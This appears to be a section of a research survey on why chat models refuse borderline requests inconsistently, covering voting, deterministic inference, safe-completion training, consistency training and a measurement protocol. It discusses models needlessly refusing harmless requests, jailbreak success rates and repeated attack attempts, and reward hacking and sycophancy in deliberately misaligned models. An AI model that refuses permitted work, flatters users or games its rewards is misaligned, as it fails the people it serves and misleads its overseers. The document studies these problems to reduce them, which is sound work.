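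Declining to decide works best when somebody else can decide. A chat model that declines still has to respond, and most users would take "I can't decide" as a refusal. Suppose 80 of 101 models would answer a request. A system using a simple majority vote would answer it, but self-consistency is only 0.67, so a system that refuses whenever models disagree too much would refuse it. The second system would consistently over-refuse unless the developer had a better fallback, such as human review or a partial answer.

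### Relying less on uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues aim to make a chat model rely less on reward scores that vary between training runs. During reinforcement learning, they multiply the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model by the variance of the response's score. If all responses to a prompt have the same variance, this is equivalent to changing the penalty's weight, β, for that prompt.

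For example, suppose one reward model favours refusing by 0.1 and another favours answering by 0.1. With β = 0.1 and even reference odds, a heavier penalty has this effect:

| Penalty | Refusals after training with the first reward model | Refusals after training with the second | Two users of the same chat model get different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| Five times as large | 55% | 45% | 50% |

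The two chat models become more alike, but each becomes less predictable to its users. The outcome depends on the starting model. If the starting model refused the request 95% of the time, the heavier penalty would keep both chat models' refusal rates close to 95%.

Banerjee and colleagues tested seven combinations of language model and reward source, training 80 models with each method per combination. The new method made the variance of the models' average rewards 2.5 to 9 times lower and left the mean about the same. With GPT-2, a small, old model, the share of trained models that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. With Mistral-7B and scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share fell only from 48% to 41%.

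These results concern averages over many prompts, so eighty models could have nearly identical average rewards and still refuse different requests. Most of the tests used rewards that measured the aesthetic value of a text, so they provide little evidence about refusals. The method requires an estimate of uncertainty for every score, either from several reward models or from a language model that gives a range. It also helps less when all scores are about equally uncertain. In one test, narrowing the scale from 1–100 to 1–10 reduced the improvement in variance from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8.

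### Making the software deterministic

Even at temperature 0, rounding can differ between batches of different sizes and change a response. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how to prevent this. The software may split up sums differently for small batches to keep every processor core busy. The hardware isn't behaving randomly, since the same matrix multiplication gives identical results 1,000 times in a row on one chip.

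The solution is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different responses with standard software and only one with the modified version.

The main drawback is slower generation. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of ten ordinary requests and one that needed a deterministic response. All 11 had to use slower, deterministic operations, and total output per second fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the fast operations and verifies every token. *MarginGate* (2026) saves time by verifying a token only when the model's leading candidates are nearly tied. *CoRun* (2026) aims to recover the lost speed by padding inputs with filler, and tests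 this on three large open models, including DeepSeek-V3.

Deterministic software makes a response repeatable, but it can also hide how arbitrary the response is. Suppose two training runs produce models A and B, and 1,000 people send the same harmless request. At temperature 1, A refuses 55% of the time and B refuses 45% of the time, depending on the first word. At temperature 0, each model always gives its more likely response:

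| Setting | People refused by A | People refused by B | Does repeating the request reveal variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | about 550 | about 450 | Yes |
| Temperature 0 | 1,000 | 0 | No |

If the developer releases A at temperature 0, its flip rate on this request is zero, yet the choice of training run has decided the outcome for all 1,000 people. Deterministic software still helps the developer investigate a reported refusal by reproducing it exactly. But the developer needs a second training run to find this kind of arbitrariness.

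### Taking a majority vote

Software can also sample several responses, label each as a refusal or an answer, and return one from the majority. Here is the probability that two people who send the same request get different decisions:

| Probability that one response is a refusal | Single response | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 29% |
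| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting makes responses more consistent when the model clearly leans one way, but it doesn't help when the model is evenly split. With enough votes, everyone gets the model's more common decision, so voting can hide differences between training runs just as temperature 0 does.

Larsen measured how often the majority label from a few responses matches that from a larger sample, using 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each harmful prompt at several temperatures. A single response matched the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the smaller samples were part of the 20. At temperature 1, one response matched the majority of five for 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 94.8%.

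Voting also makes repeated attempts at a harmful request less effective. If the model refuses 80% of the time, taking a majority vote over five responses for each attempt lowers the chance of getting an answer within ten attempts from 89% to 45%. In Larsen's data, an attacker could expect a harmful answer within five attempts for 69% of the prompts that a model had complied with at least once.

Voting among five full responses takes about five times as much computation as generating one. Since the opening words usually determine whether a model refuses, a developer might save most of the extra computation by sampling only the first few words of each response. This would work less well for reasoning models, because their long chain of thought often determines whether they refuse.

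### Giving a partial answer

Some requests seem borderline only because the model has to choose between full help and none. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models to give as much help as the safety policy allows. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

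reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores range from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can earn something if it explains itself and offers a useful alternative.

The third option can make refusals less sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose a refusal with alternatives has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1, and a partial answer scores 0.7 and 1. A full answer has a helpfulness score of 1, but its safety is uncertain. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give each kind of response, the ideal results are:

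| Safety score of a full answer | Refusals, without a partial option | Refusals, with a partial option | Partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 73% | 11% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 11% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 9% | 67% |

By contrast, a heavy per-response safety penalty can make a close decision more sensitive to such errors. Users are also treated less unequally when some get a full answer and others a partial one than when some get a full answer and others get nothing.

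Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with a new model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated both models' responses to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, some of them benign. They rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automated tests, however, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

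These tests measured safety and helpfulness, not consistency. The researchers graded four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts but reported averages, which don't show how often the four agreed. Giving partial answers also replaces one boundary with another. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a model must judge whether a response would "materially lower the barrier" to harm, and models could disagree about how much detail does that. If a developer counts partial answers as compliance, its refusal rate may fall even though some users with harmless requests still don't get the help they need.

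*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It adjusts the model's internal activity as it responds, aiming to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. This could leave users better off after an arbitrary refusal, but it isn't designed to make refusals less arbitrary.

### Reasoning from rules and past decisions

OpenAI's safe-completion training builds on an earlier method called deliberative alignment. A model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes unsafe examples, and the developer trains the chat model on the rest without showing it the policy. The chat model learns to recall the policy and reason from it.

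This gives reviewers a stated reason to check, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. OpenAI trained its o3 model this way. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same information about igniting pyrotechnic material. o3 treated one as a technical calculation and answered in full. It refused the other, which was worded more suspiciously, and cited the policy.

A developer could also keep a record of decisions on disputed requests and show the model the most similar ones, as courts use precedents. Reviewers could then see which earlier decision the model had followed and correct it if necessary. But if the first decision was arbitrary, the record would spread it to later requests. The model would also have to judge which precedent was most similar, and small changes in wording could affect that judgement too.

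Matched examples can teach a distinction more directly. López-Ávila and colleagues tried adding matched pairs of harmful and harmless political requests to their training data. These are the results on their 1,539 test pairs:

| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Difference (Youden's J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without matched pairs | 32.94% | 91.88% | 0.59 |
| With matched pairs | 4.16% | 87.72% | 0.84 |

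The matched pairs prevented about 443 needless refusals but also led to about 64 fewer refusals of harmful requests. The first change is far larger than the differences between seeds in the same study, but the second is only slightly larger, so its size is less certain. This method works only where the developer can say which request in each pair should be answered.

### Training for the same response to different wordings

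Consistency training teaches a model to treat related prompts alike. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same response it gave to a plain prompt when irrelevant or manipulative text is added to that prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to have similar internal activity on the two prompts just before it responds.

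For jailbreaks, they used harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The averages across tests show the cost:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

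The figures in the last column are imprecise because they come from only 191 harmless requests, all of which looked harmful. Every training example taught the model to refuse, which may explain why BCT also increased over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce over-refusal. A developer could also reverse the method by training on harmless requests that the model answers when they are worded plainly but refuses when they are reworded.

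Consistency training requires that the model already respond correctly to the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts to which the model had responded safely, and warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. People may not agree on the right response to a borderline request. If the model answers one wording and refuses another, consistency training teaches it to treat both the way it treats whichever wording the developer chose as the reference.

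Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger more broadly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but tended to increase sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

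Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes a flaw more common if responses with higher scores are more likely to have it. Suppose a developer trains a model on its own most confident responses, and needless refusals tend to have higher confidence than answers because they use stock phrases. The model would then become more consistent by refusing more harmless requests. Africa and Mani didn't test refusals. Their experiments also suggest that training a model on its own responses can change its behaviour even without selecting the highest-scoring ones.

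### How a developer could measure the problem

A developer can measure variation from training and sampling together:

1. Collect borderline prompts from real use, without selecting those that an existing model refused.
2. Train several models with the same data and recipe but different seeds, repeating pretraining if possible.
3. Record their refusal rates, then adjust the models until the rates match on a separate set of prompts.
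4. Sample several responses to each borderline prompt at the settings users get, and record whether the model or a filter refused.
5. Label the responses with a judge model, and have people label a sample to estimate its errors.
6. Report overlap and self-consistency beside the refusal rate, with a correction for judge error.
7. Review the unstable prompts by hand.

Matching refusal rates separates disagreement about which requests to refuse from differences in overall strictness. The original rates are still worth reporting, because users would notice if a new model were stricter.

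The following numbers are illustrative. A developer trains five models, each with a refusal rate of 30% on 1,000 borderline prompts, and samples ten responses to every prompt from each model. That makes 50,000 responses, fewer than Larsen collected. The prompts fall into four groups, which the developer doesn't know in advance:

| Number of prompts | How the five models respond |
|---|---|
| 600 | All always answer |
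| 200 | All always refuse |
| 100 | One model always does the opposite of the other four |
| 100 | Each refuses half the time |

In the third group, the odd one out refuses 50 prompts and answers 50, and each model takes this role equally often. The judge mislabels 2% of responses at random. The expected results are:

| Measure | From the judge's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 30.8% | 30% |
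| Two responses from the same model disagree | 8.5% | 5% |
| Two responses from different models disagree | 12.2% | 9% |
| Self-consistency | 87.8% | 91% |
| Overlap between two models' refusals | 67% | 74% |

Overlap is the number of prompts that both models refuse, divided by the number that at least one refuses, using one response from each model. It would be about 18% if the models' refusals were unrelated. After correction, sampling alone accounts for 5 percentage points of the 9% disagreement between models, and differences between training runs account for the other 4.

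If the judge mislabels a share e of responses, its errors change whether two labels match with probability f = 2e(1 − e), which is 3.9% here. The correction is

true disagreement = (measured disagreement − f) / (1 − 2f)

The developer can estimate f by having the judge label the same responses twice. Each model needs a separate check, because the rate can differ between them. Larsen's judge inconsistently labelled 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Labelling twice doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge repeats, so the developer also needs the human labels. If such mistakes are common, the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes independent errors.

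For the manual review, the developer might select every prompt on which at least five of the 50 labels differ from the most common one. That would be about 200 prompts, including about three that appear unstable only because of judge errors. Suppose reviewers decide that existing policy requires answering 110 of them and refusing 30. The developer can turn those 140 into training examples. For the other 60, it can write a clearer rule, provide a partial answer, or decide that either response is acceptable and say so publicly.

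The reviewers should also check some of the stable refusals and try rewording the requests, because a model that refused every request with an odd number of words would be perfectly self-consistent but arbitrary. If they examine 50 of the 200 prompts that every model refuses and find no good reason for five of the refusals, then about 20 of the 200 refusals probably have no good reason.
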